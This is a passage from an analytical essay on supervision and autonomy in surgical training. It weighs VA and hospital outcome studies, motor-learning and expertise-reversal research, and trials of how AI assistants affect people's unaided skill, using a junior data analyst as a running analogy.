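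They did this by propensity score matching. They first estimated how likely the attending was to stay unscrubbed, using what the hospital recorded before the operation, including the procedure, the year, whether the operation was an emergency, and the patient's age, health and ability to manage daily life. They then paired each operation without a scrubbed attending with one that had nearly the same estimated likelihood but in which the attending did scrub. This accounts for confounding by indication to the extent that the records capture what the attending considered.

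In 137,749 matched pairs, deaths within 30 days were about equally common in both groups (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no difference; confidence interval 0.97 to 1.11). Any real difference was therefore probably no more than one or two deaths per 1,000 operations. Oliver and colleagues concluded that efforts to increase residents' autonomy are "both safe and needed".

A second team used the same database to match 11,181 pairs of common general operations, such as appendectomies and hernia repairs. It also found no significant difference in deaths or complications.

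*Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon* (Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) appears to show the opposite. It covers 862,425 non-emergency VA operations in which a resident was the main surgeon. The attending scrubbed in for 85% of them. Kashner and colleagues estimated that if those attendings had not scrubbed in, 2.03 more patients per 1,000 would have died within 30 days, in addition to the 14.54 per 1,000 who did. The interval is wide, from 0.04 to 4.26 extra deaths per 1,000. They also estimated about six more patients per 1,000 with complications and 11 more readmissions.

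The researchers estimated that attendings who scrubbed in may have prevented 13,700 deaths across the VA over 15 years. The interval runs from 270 to 28,800, so the estimate is better evidence that attendings prevented some deaths than of how many they prevented.

In these studies, attendings who had not scrubbed were seldom far away. In Kashner's data, they were in the operating room for 91% of such operations and elsewhere in the surgical suite for the rest. Most of these residents were still at level 2 on the five-level scale. The VA studies therefore mostly compare attendings who could physically help with the operation with attendings who could only watch and talk. They don't show how patients fare when the supervisor has gone home.

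### What if the attending had chosen differently?

Oliver and colleagues asked what would have happened if the attending had scrubbed in operations where the attending stayed unscrubbed. Kashner and colleagues asked the opposite question about a different set of operations, those in which the attending did scrub. Neither group could observe these counterfactual outcomes, so both had to estimate them from other operations.

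The table below compares the two in deaths per 1,000 operations, using the deaths in Kashner's data. For operations where the attending did not scrub in, the table assumes that scrubbing in would have made no difference, as the matched studies suggest.

| Operations | If the attending scrubs | If the attending does not scrub |
|---|---|---|
| Those where the attending in fact did not scrub | about 12 (estimate) | 12.3 (observed) |
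| Those where the attending in fact scrubbed | 14.5 (observed) | 16.6 (estimate) |

Both answers can be true if attendings choose well which operations to join. Suppose they scrub in when the anatomy looks awkward or the resident seems unsure, and leave a routine hernia repair to a resident who has done 50. Patients would sometimes die if attendings stayed out of the awkward cases, even though scrubbing in for the hernia repair would save nobody.

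If this is right, the finding that patients came to no harm in the operations left to residents does not justify leaving residents the rest. Oliver's recommendation of more autonomy goes beyond what the matched pairs can support, because it would have attendings stand back from operations in which they now scrub. The results apply to those operations only if they resemble the ones already left to residents.

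In Kashner's unadjusted data, the death rate was higher when the attending scrubbed (14.5 per 1,000) than when the attending did not (12.3). This is confounding by indication again, since attendings scrubbed for more complex operations. Scrubbing appeared to save lives only after adjustment. Because adjustment reversed the result, the finding depends heavily on whether the researchers adjusted for the right things.

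The crude death figures favour operations without a scrubbed attending. Kashner and colleagues interpret their adjusted result as favouring scrubbed attendings, yet they print both differences with the same minus sign. This is probably a slip, because their text is clear about the adjusted result.

### How much one estimate can tell

Kashner's analysis gives less support than the table suggests to the idea that attendings choose well. The matched studies estimated the effect of scrubbing for the operations in which attendings had stayed unscrubbed. Kashner and colleagues couldn't use matching to estimate the effect for the 733,997 operations with a scrubbed attending, because there were too few operations without one to match each of them. Instead, they put all the operations into one regression, which estimates how the odds of death vary with scrubbing while holding other recorded factors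 constant.

Their main result is a single estimate from that model, that the odds of death are 14% higher without a scrubbed attending. A single estimate can't show that scrubbing mattered in some operations and not in others. For the operations where the attending stayed unscrubbed, it implies that scrubbing would have meant about 1.5 fewer deaths per 1,000. Yet Kashner and colleagues accept from the matched studies that the effect there is zero. The contrast between the two groups of operations comes from comparing two teams' results, and neither team tested it.

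Chance could explain much of the contrast. Oliver's confidence interval includes the possibility of no difference, and Kashner's barely excludes it. Both intervals would fit a small effect that was the same in every operation, such as a 2% change in the odds of death. In that case, attendings would not be especially good at choosing when to scrub. Scrubbing would always help a little, but too little for the matched studies to detect.

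The regression also has to estimate the effect of scrubbing entirely from the kinds of operation in which some attendings scrubbed and others did not. If every attending scrubs for a certain difficult procedure, there are no cases without a scrubbed attending for comparison. Applying the estimate to that procedure means assuming that scrubbing has the same effect there as elsewhere, although residents may need help most in such operations.

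Kashner and colleagues estimated the effect by specialty, and the results vary widely. The middle column below is calculated from their counts of operations.

| Specialty | Operations where the attending did not scrub | Odds of death without a scrubbed attending (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Thoracic | 4% | 76% higher (24% to 148% higher) |
| Peripheral vascular | 7% | 56% higher (31% to 86% higher) |
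| Orthopaedic | 21% | 38% higher (17% to 62% higher) |
| General | 10% | 10% lower (23% lower to 6% higher) |
| Urology | 27% | 21% lower (3% to 35% lower) |

Some of this is consistent with attendings choosing well when to scrub. Thoracic surgeons nearly always scrub, and the estimated harm from not scrubbing is greatest in their operations. Urologists stay unscrubbed most often, and their patients seem to come to no harm. But orthopaedic attendings stay unscrubbed in a fifth of operations despite a sizeable estimated increase in deaths, so either many of them are choosing badly or the estimate is wrong.

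An attending who scrubs in is unlikely to cause deaths, so a likelier explanation for the urology result is that urologists scrub in for patients who are sicker than their records show. If the model doesn't account for something that important in urology, the other results may have the same problem.

Missing information of that kind would make scrubbing look worse than it is, so the true benefit could be larger than Kashner's estimate. But other missing information could make scrubbing look better than it is. Attendings might, for instance, leave residents small procedures on patients who are already dying, and those deaths would be wrongly attributed to the attending's absence. Kashner and colleagues ran statistical tests for leftover confounding and found no sign of it, though they acknowledge that such tests can't prove there is no bias.

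### Operations that change hands partway

An attending can change the level of supervision during an operation. Kumar, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes*, looked at ten years of heart operations at Royal Papworth Hospital in Cambridge. Senior residents began 917 of them without a scrubbed consultant. In 114 of these, or 12%, the consultant scrubbed in partway through, because of a complication or to move the operation along.

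Kumar and colleagues excluded those 114. They matched the remaining 803 with operations led by consultants and found similar results. Six of the residents' patients died in hospital, as did 12 of the consultants'. They conclude that autonomous operating is safe in suitable cases.

The comparison favors the residents because it leaves out many of the operations that went badly. When a consultant decides to stay unscrubbed, nobody knows which operations will go badly, so a fair test of that decision has to include all 917. If six of the 114 patients had died, for example, the residents' group would have had 12 deaths in 917 operations, or 1.3%, close to the consultants' 1.5%. That would still be a good result, but it would apply to residents with a consultant ready to step in.

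The number of deaths is also small. The interval for deaths in hospital runs from an 81% reduction in the odds to a 33% increase, although Kumar and colleagues say their intervals exclude any clinically important difference in deaths.

The VA studies have a similar weakness. They count an attending as scrubbed even if the attending only came in to stop a haemorrhage. When an operation goes wrong under a resident and the attending steps in, it is therefore counted in the scrubbed group, which makes scrubbing look more dangerous and standing back look safer. Oliver's reassuring result could hide some harm, and Kashner's estimate of the benefit could be too low.

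### Choosing which cases to supervise

Unlike the surgical studies, both trials tested more supervision for everybody. Finn's attendings joined the round for every established patient, and Kerlin's intensivists stayed all night whether or not anyone was in danger. If an attending's presence helps only one patient in 50, averaging over all 50 almost hides the benefit, but it doesn't hide the residents' loss of autonomy.

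In the VA, by contrast, attendings chose which operations to leave to residents, and the results are weak evidence that this choice matters. Patients seem to have done no worse in those operations, but they might have done worse if attendings had stood back from the others too. Together with the trials, these results give hospitals little reason to supervise every case more closely, and some reason to keep supervising the cases in which attendings now think they are needed.

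It is still unknown how well attendings decide when to let trainees operate unsupervised, and they often decide without written rules. *Letter to the editor regarding "Operating without direct supervision"* (2025) cites a survey of paediatric surgery in which only seven of 44 training programmes had formal criteria for this decision. Even if attendings choose well on average, those who trust everyone or no one can make some very poor choices.

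In a better study, attendings would write down before each operation whether they would scrub and how sure they were. Where an attending thought either course would be safe, the researchers could choose one at random. They would then compare patients' outcomes by the initial decision, regardless of what happened later. Such a study could not and should not include cases in which attendings refused to stand back, but it could show whether attendings have doubts about the right cases.

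Records of the junior analyst's queries would mislead in the same way as surgical records. Suppose the assistant checks her queries when they combine several tables but doesn't check simple counts. In one month, six of the 100 combined queries it checks still contain a mistake when colleagues use the figures, as do two of the 100 unchecked counts. Combined queries are harder, and perhaps 15 of them would have been wrong without the checks, but a developer who compared only 6% with 2% might decide that the checks were useless or even harmful.

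The developer could do what Oliver did and match the unchecked counts with similar queries that the assistant happened to check. If both had the same number of mistakes, the assistant could reasonably go on leaving simple counts unchecked, but that evidence would not justify it in no longer checking the combined queries.

To find out whether those checks help, the developer could have the assistant skip some at random while a senior analyst reviews every result before anyone uses it. This is much easier than the equivalent experiment in surgery, because the senior analyst can correct a wrong total before it does harm. If the assistant notices a serious mistake partway through a query it had meant to leave alone and steps in, the developer should still count that query among those left to the analyst.

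## Does acting alone make trainees better?

The usual reason for leaving some patients to residents, when hospitals can do so without harming the patients, is that residents learn to act alone partly by acting alone. According to Ludmerer, medical educators have believed since the late nineteenth century that the best way to produce good doctors is to give trainees real authority over patients' care. He calls it axiomatic that nobody is a mature physician before learning to take full responsibility.

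A surgeon who has repaired 50 hernias will usually do the next one better than one who has repaired five, whoever stood beside them. The stronger claim about independence is that a resident learns something from a repair done without the attending's help that she would not learn from the same repair with help. Perhaps she has to decide where to cut without checking the attending's face, and has to notice her own mistakes because nobody will stop her.

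In a fair test, two groups of residents would perform the same number of similar operations, with the attending scrubbed in for only one group. Researchers would later compare how well each group operated alone. Surgeons more often argue from trends, ratings and surveys, which make it hard to separate the effect of independence from the effect of practice.

### Fewer operations without a scrubbed attending

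American surgical residents have been operating without a scrubbed attending less often, at least in VA hospitals. On teaching services there, the share of such operations fell from 14.0% in 2004–2008 to 10.0% in 2009–2013 and 7.8% in 2014–2019. Their number fell from about 58,000 to 35,000, although the total number of operations rose.

In *Are Graduating Surgical Residents Ready for Practice?*, Lazar, Lin and Johnson (2026) suggest several reasons why residents now get less autonomy, including legal limits on what attendings may delegate. Paperwork also keeps residents out of the operating room. In one study they cite, residents spent about 30% of an 80-hour week on documentation and electronic records.

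The 80-hour limit, which dates from 2003, seems to matter less than many surgeons assume. Lazar and colleagues cite a review of 26 studies that found no substantial link between the limit and the number of operations residents did. If residents do about as many operations as before but fewer of them alone, that would be a useful natural experiment on the effect of independence. It would need comparable measurements of graduates' skill from before and after independence fell, but the best-known study of their skill covers only 16 months.

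### How ready graduates are

In that study, Brian George of the University of Michigan and his colleagues had attendings at 14 programmes rate residents through the SIMPL phone app. The Hospitalist reports that 437 raters gave 8,526 ratings of 522 residents between September 2015 and December 2016. The table shows how often attendings rated residents competent in their last six months of training. Its figures come from *Study identifies gaps in surgical trainees’ readiness*, MDedge's news report of the meeting where George presented the results.

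| Operation | Rated competent |
|---|---|
| Appendectomy | 96% |
| Partial colectomy (removing part of the large bowel) | 71% |
| The five most often rated core operations, combined | 84% |
| Other core operations | 74% |

"Competent" meant practice-ready or better. Residents did worst at less common or more difficult operations, as one would expect if practice matters. Ratings also depended on how complicated the patient's case was. After adjusting for how strict the raters were, the researchers estimated that a typical resident finishing training had a 92% chance of a competent rating for a straightforward partial colectomy and an 82% chance for a complicated one.

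In the same six months, residents had what George called meaningful autonomy in 77% of core operations, but "supervision only", the top level of the Zwisch scale, in 33%. Attendings therefore judged most of these residents competent, though they usually didn't leave the whole operation to them. This seems to count against the view that surgeons become competent only by acting alone. But the attendings were rating operations they had supervised, so their ratings can't show how the residents would have managed without an attending available.

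Attendings may withhold independence even when they think a trainee is ready. Lazar and colleagues describe a 2024 study of cancer surgery in which trainees who performed at a practice-ready level or better received the lowest level of supervision in fewer than a quarter of cases. For some advanced operations, though, trainees may not be ready. *SIMPL data, complex procedures* found that chief residents had limited readiness for weight-loss surgery, and even less for operations on the oesophagus and stomach.

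Surveys of graduates' readiness contradict one another. In a 2013 survey that Lazar and colleagues cite, 43% of directors of specialist fellowships said new fellows could not safely do 30 minutes of a basic operation by themselves. In a 2014 survey, about 90% of younger surgeons said they had been prepared for practice, but senior surgeons thought more than half of their younger colleagues had not been. The younger surgeons may have overrated themselves, and the senior surgeons may have been comparing them with a flattering memory of their own training.

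*American Board of Surgery Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* (2021) reports a later survey, from January 2020, of 1,049 residents in their final year. The residents reported how often others had changed their assessments and operative plans for four kinds of surgical problem over the previous six months. The average answer was "rarely", and about 90% of residents had reached the expected level of independence. If they remembered accurately, this is encouraging evidence about their judgement, but the survey did not measure how well they operated.

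In the survey, residents were also less likely to decide independently if their programme required attendings to scrub in (P = 0.022). We would expect this if acting alone makes trainees better. But in the same analysis, residents who trained in their home town were also less likely to decide independently, and that association was even clearer (P < 0.001). Few people would conclude that surgeons must move away to learn. Large surveys often turn up associations like these, which are hard to interpret.

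### When attendings say they would step back

*The Path to Independence* (Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger dataset, the American Board of Surgery's EPA ratings. It analysed 186,242 ratings of 9,966 residents at 344 programmes from July 2023 to July 2025. For each activity, it looked for the year of training at which more than half of residents averaged "indirect supervision" or better for the operation itself.

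| Year of training | Activity | Residents at indirect supervision or better |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Soft tissue infection | 56.9% |
| Third | Skin tumours | 78.1% |
| Third | Appendicitis | 65.3% |
| Third | Breast disease | 61.2% |
| Third | Abdominal wall hernia | 52.7% |
| Third | Gallbladder disease | 52.5% |
| Fourth | Colon disease | 81.6% |
| Fourth | Inguinal (groin) hernia | 81.4% |
| Fourth | Thyroid and parathyroid disease | 66.7% |
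| Fourth | Renal replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 56.6% |

Diaconescu and colleagues want programmes to use these figures as benchmarks. For example, a fourth-year resident who still needs direct supervision for appendicitis is behind most of her peers and may need extra teaching. The figures seem good enough for that, although each resident has few ratings. Only 58,914 of the ratings were for operations themselves, or about six per resident over two years, spread over many activities.

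In George's study, the share of core operations in which attendings rated residents practice-ready rose from 12% in the first year of training to 77% in the last. Over the same years, the share of all operations in which residents had meaningful autonomy rose from 15% to 66%. This doesn't show that autonomy improved the ratings, because with each year of training residents also do more operating, teaching, reading and watching other surgeons, and any of these could explain the rise.

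Skill may also cause independence. Attendings give more freedom to residents who have improved, and surgeons generally think they should. *Is the operative autonomy granted to a resident consistent with operative performance* counts an attending's decision as consistent when a practice-ready resident gets meaningful autonomy, or when a resident who isn't ready doesn't. If attendings always met this standard, the most independent residents would be the most skilled, even if independence had taught them nothing.

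The Board's ratings are also prospective, so a rising rating means that attendings have become more willing to grant independence. It can't be evidence of how acting independently affected trainees.

In a commentary for the American College of Surgeons, surgeons who favour autonomy call it an "attractive concept" but say they have too little data to tell how much of it would teach residents best without harming patients. Finn's trial of ward rounds at least assigned supervision at random. Residents felt less autonomous when the attending was there, but that doesn't show they learned less.

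### Does constant feedback create dependence?

Outside medicine, researchers can control how much help each learner gets. In 1984, Salmoni and colleagues proposed the guidance hypothesis about how people learn movements. It predicts that feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice but harms later performance without feedback. Suppose someone is learning to press a lever with a set force, and a screen shows her error after each press. She can use the screen to correct her next press, so she may never learn to feel when she is pressing too hard. Once the screen is off, she should do worse than someone who saw her error after only half the presses.

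If this were generally true, it would be a good reason for supervisors to hold back. Textbooks present it as a basic principle, but experiments have had conflicting results. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, 27 people practised a complex movement for two days. One group got feedback about when they were applying force on every attempt, another got it on half their attempts, and a control group got none. On the third day, everyone did the movement without feedback. The group that had received constant feedback performed better than the control group, and the half-feedback group came in between. The researchers had expected constant feedback to help with a skill this complex, at least until learners reached a certain level.

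A small medical trial fits the hypothesis a little better. Sattelmayer, Elsig and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles*, describe an experiment by Walsh and colleagues in which 30 medical students practised colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera, on a simulator. Half received feedback while they worked and half afterwards. A week later, the students who had received feedback afterwards did much better on a changed version of the task, by 0.94 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 1.70), but no better on the original task. When Sattelmayer and colleagues pooled three trials with a delayed test of the original task, the combined result favoured feedback during the work, though not clearly. They rated every trial in their review as at high risk of bias.

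Another simulator trial compared novices who received feedback from an experienced supervisor with novices who trained independently. According to *The impact of constructive feedback on training*, the supervised group reached experts' standards faster on two measures and never perforated the simulated bowel, while the independent group perforated it seven times. In tests some weeks later, neither group had lost much skill. The feedback seems to have helped the supervised novices without making them dependent on it, although the trial had only 22 participants.

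The largest summary of the evidence does not support the hypothesis. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found that giving less feedback had no significant effect during practice, immediately afterwards or after a delay. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, a preregistered analysis of 37 studies from much the same literature, found that people given less feedback did slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations immediately after practice and 0.21 after a delay. Chance could easily explain the difference between these two effects.

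McKay and colleagues also found that most of the experiments were far too small, so the hypothesis may still be true in some conditions. In an earlier analysis, Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) found the predicted reversal only in particular laboratory tasks with extensive practice. They concluded only that teachers need not comment on every attempt. These findings suggest that a supervisor can often say less without harming the trainee, but not that saying less will make the trainee better.

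### When help stops being useful

There is stronger evidence that the right kind of help depends on what the learner already knows. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews experiments in which methods that helped novices either did not help more advanced learners or held them back, a pattern called the expertise reversal effect. "Expertise" here means only familiarity with a narrow kind of task, which people can gain in a few weeks.

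Kalyuga attributes the effect to the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. A novice solving a problem without guidance tries things more or less at random, which uses up the attention she needs for learning. A worked example, a problem with its solution written out, gives her the knowledge she lacks. Someone who already has that knowledge must compare the example with what she knows, which takes effort and teaches her little.

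In one experiment, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller taught 17 trainees to write equations for electrical relay circuits. Some studied worked examples, while others designed circuits on a screen and then wrote the equations themselves. At first, the trainees who studied worked examples did better by 0.69 standard deviations. After all the trainees had completed several intensive training sessions, those who wrote the equations themselves were ahead by 0.33 standard deviations.

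With only 17 people, the later difference could be chance. Kalyuga and his colleagues also published a related study of trade apprentices in 2001, and its results are less clear than its summary. In the first experiment, the advantage of worked examples shrank from 0.90 standard deviations to 0.23 as the apprentices gained experience, but did not reverse. In the second, solving problems became clearly better than studying worked examples with experience, but worked examples had no advantage at the start. Most of the effects for advanced learners in the review are negative, so the pattern is unlikely to be pure chance. But Kalyuga selected studies that bear on the effect, and studies that failed to find it may be missing. It seems safer to say that guidance stops helping as people learn than that it usually becomes harmful.

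Researchers also disagree about the cause. In a study by McNamara and colleagues, readers who knew a subject well answered harder questions better after reading a text with fewer explanations. McNamara's team thought these readers had to think more actively to fill the gaps. Kalyuga thinks instead that explanations of what readers already know take extra effort to process, partly because advanced learners in similar experiments reported less mental effort without them. If McNamara's team is right, a teacher should sometimes leave out things the learner could work out, whereas on Kalyuga's account it is enough to leave out what the learner already knows.

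Medical educators have begun to apply the effect. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* advises teachers to judge how much structure learners need by their stage of development, not just by their year of training. This advice supports the "graduated" part of graduated entrustment, including close guidance at the beginning.

The experiments support the "independence" part much less. Studying a worked example is like watching at level 1, and solving a problem is like doing the work at a later level. The experiments are therefore good evidence for moving a trainee from watching to doing once she knows enough, but they provide little evidence about whether a resident who already does the operation learns more when the attending leaves the room. On that question, medicine still relies mainly on tradition, surveys and the opinions of people who trained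 that way.

### What the analyst learns by writing her own queries

One experiment in Kalyuga's review is close to the junior analyst's situation. Tuovinen and Sweller taught students to use a database program, either through worked examples or by letting them explore it with little guidance. Among 17 novices, those with worked examples did better by 0.91 standard deviations. Among 15 students who knew more, those who explored did better by 0.31, but that difference is too small to mean much in a group of that size.

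In her first weeks, then, the analyst would probably learn more about combining tables by studying a query that the assistant wrote and explained than by struggling to write one alone. Once she can combine tables reliably, the explanations would mostly waste her time, and she should write the queries herself.

Whether the assistant should also stop checking her work is a separate decision. She can write every query herself while the assistant reads each one before she runs it, which gives her practice without independence. She loses nothing by this if practice alone teaches her, but if something like the guidance hypothesis holds for queries, she may come to rely on the assistant to notice double counting and never get into the habit of looking for it.

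The assistant could instead comment only after she says that she has finished and checked the query. She would have to look for the mistake first, but a wrong total would still not reach finance. The colonoscopy trial weakly supports this timing. Letting her decide when she wants comments may not help much. *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (McKay, 2022) found that, in studies of movement, letting learners control their own practice had a small benefit that could not be distinguished from zero.

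An employer could run the fair test that is difficult to run in surgery. Two groups of new analysts would write the same 30 queries. The assistant would comment on each line for one group and only on finished queries for the other. A month later, both groups would work on the practice database without the assistant, and the employer would compare how many orders each group double-counted.

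## What AI help does to people's own skill

Researchers have already run trials much like the one proposed for new analysts. In each trial, they gave one group an AI assistant, withheld it from another group, and then tested the unaided performance of both.

### Why work done with help is a poor guide

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known of these trials, run at a high school in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than students who practised without one, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without it. The students didn't notice the decline, according to *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026).

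Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with AI help available to two thirds of them, then alone again. The researchers used each person's speed in the middle period to predict their final speed, in correctly placed objects per minute. The prediction was too high by 0.22 for people who had asked for help and too low by 0.15 for everyone else. Two people with the same speed in the middle period could therefore differ by about 0.37 in final speed, roughly a tenth of the average final speed.

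An assistant that judges the junior analyst by the queries they wrote together will make the same mistake, and so will a company that studies its usage logs. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such logs cover many people but don't show whether they are learning, which controlled studies can show only on a smaller scale.

Withdrawing AI help is also hard to enforce. In a pilot for their study of programmers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that 35% of the people asked to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Online studies without such checks may understate AI's effects, because secret AI use makes the groups with and without AI more alike.

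### Losses after a short period of use

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that Bastani's trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, with four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the maths curriculum.

Shen and Tamkin's main study was much smaller but closer to the analyst's situation. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had a chatbot that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

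The programmers with the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

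The chatbot group saved little time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. They took 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the group without AI, and the difference could be due to chance. Four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the last task, but as a group they learned more.

The widest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the chatbot ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. This is a worrying skill for the analyst to lose, because somebody has to find errors like double counting. But the quiz didn't ask anyone to write code, so the study can't show which group would have done the next task better.

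*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with a simpler design. Participants worked through a set of problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

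| Experiment | Participants analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) | Difference in solving, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, no pretest | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 |

The top row probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The control group therefore lost about a quarter of its members and the AI group only 3%, which left the control group with stronger problem solvers. Liu and colleagues noticed this and added a pretest to the next experiment. In that experiment the loss was smaller, at six percentage points, and the difference in skipping could have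 been due to chance. The claim that AI makes people give up therefore rests mainly on the reading experiment, the smallest of the three.

The AI group had less practice during the ten minutes with the chatbot, which may be enough to explain the result. A session that short is very unlikely to have erased anyone's knowledge of fractions. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel slow. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, so anyone who felt that way could skip problems without losing money.

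### Students who learned more with AI

Ordinary chatbots don't always do harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write a 500-word essay on it. Half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did. Everyone took a test without AI straight afterwards and another a week later.

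Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test, where the control group averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations). The essays they then wrote without AI were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations. During the original session they spent a little less time writing and a little more reading and searching.

The difference in incentives may explain why a chatbot helped these students but hurt Shen and Tamkin's programmers. The students' pay depended on their performance, whereas the programmers received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could. Someone in a hurry has good reason to take the answer and move on. The kind of learning may also matter. A chatbot can explain a fact about gene editing well enough for a student to remember it, but finding errors in code probably takes practice. Neither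 study varied the incentive, and the two differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether either explanation is right.

Assistants built for teaching have also done well:

- Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, assigned 274 people to maths practice with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or none. Only the ChatGPT group learned clearly more than the group without help, though it didn't clearly beat the human tutors' group.
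- Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with classes in which university physics students worked actively on problems. The students learned more from the tutor, according to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026).
- In British schools, human tutors supervised an AI called LearnLM and sent the vast majority of its draft messages unedited. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) calls the immediate results a success but says that measuring longer-term effects will need a different approach.

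These trials don't give a single estimate of how much AI tutoring helps, because they compare it with different alternatives, and it is much easier to improve on no help at all than on a good class.

Contractor and Reyes also mention an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Kalyuga's review of worked examples would suggest the opposite, since beginners usually gain most from seeing a finished solution. Perhaps the senior lawyers read the drafts critically while the juniors just used them.

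### Answers and hints

Bastani's trial had a third group, whose chatbot gave hints without revealing the answer. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that these students solved 127% more practice problems than the students without AI. They did about as well as those students on the test, so the hints removed the harm, but the extra success in practice led to no visible gain in skill.

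This is the best evidence that hints are safer than answers, because the researchers decided who got which. But the two chatbots differed in more than whether they gave answers. Contractor and Reyes note that teachers had designed the hints, and good hints from someone who knows the class may help more than those a chatbot produces when a developer forbids it to give answers.

In other experiments, people could use the assistant as they liked, and the researchers grouped them by type of use afterwards. Liu and colleagues asked participants in the fractions experiment that included a pretest how they had used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings. The table shows these participants' unaided scores alongside those from Bastani's study.

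| Study | No AI | Took answers | Took hints or explanations | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Baseline | 17% lower | About the same | Researchers |
| Liu and colleagues | 77% | 65% (189 people) | 76% (82 people) | Participants |
| Shen and Tamkin | 67% | 39% (4 people) | 65% (7 people) | Participants |

The agreement is striking, but the two lower rows are weaker evidence than they look. Liu's AI group also included 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI at all, and they solved 89% of the final problems. They beat the control group by 12 points even though both had worked alone, so the AI can't have caused the difference. People who didn't use it were probably better at fractions to begin with, and people who asked it for answers may have been worse. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups on the pretest, but three easy problems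 can't distinguish skill levels very finely.

In all three rows, people who took hints did about as well as people with no AI. The successful tutoring trials show that help can also improve learning, at least when the alternative is to struggle without any explanation. In Liu's experiments, the control group saw the correct solution after every mistake, so it already had some of what a tutor provides.

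Refusing to give answers has drawbacks too. Maier and colleagues cite research in which refusals discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. Some people get the answer from another chatbot instead.

### Who makes the first attempt

Many teachers would tell a student to try the problem before asking for help. Wu's puzzles offer some support for this. Each puzzle had six objects and five rules that fixed their order, and each request for help revealed where one object went. Wu and colleagues recorded how often people asked and also how long they worked before asking. They then fitted a model of how much each person's underlying ability changed between the opening and closing periods:

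change in ability = average change + a × starting ability + b × share of time spent working alone

People who spent more time working alone improved more (b = 0.125, 95% interval 0.002 to 0.246). One extra minute alone, out of 20, was associated with answers about 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster. The researchers found no relationship between improvement and the number of requests for help. This suggests that people can ask for help often and still learn if they think first.

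The evidence is weak, though, because the interval almost includes zero and people chose how long to work alone. Anyone who never asked for help also counts as having worked alone the whole time, so part of the result may reflect whether people used AI rather than when they asked for help.

Wu and colleagues randomly assigned people to lose either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request for help, where a solved puzzle earned one point. People with the smaller deduction made about twice as many requests, and their speed improved by 1.32 objects per minute, compared with 1.95 for people who had no AI. Both differences pass only a loose statistical threshold. At the end, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had the smaller deduction took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people without AI.

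Two of Shen and Tamkin's programmers are an exception to the rule about trying first. They had the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code. They averaged 86% on the quiz, the highest score of any pattern of use. During the task, they looked almost the same as the four who pasted in the AI's code and scored 39%, but they differed in what they did after receiving it. Two people are too few to prove much, but the result fits the research on worked examples.

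This is another reason for the assistant not to insist on a draft from the analyst in her early weeks, as long as it then asks her about the query it wrote.

### Leaving the choice to the user

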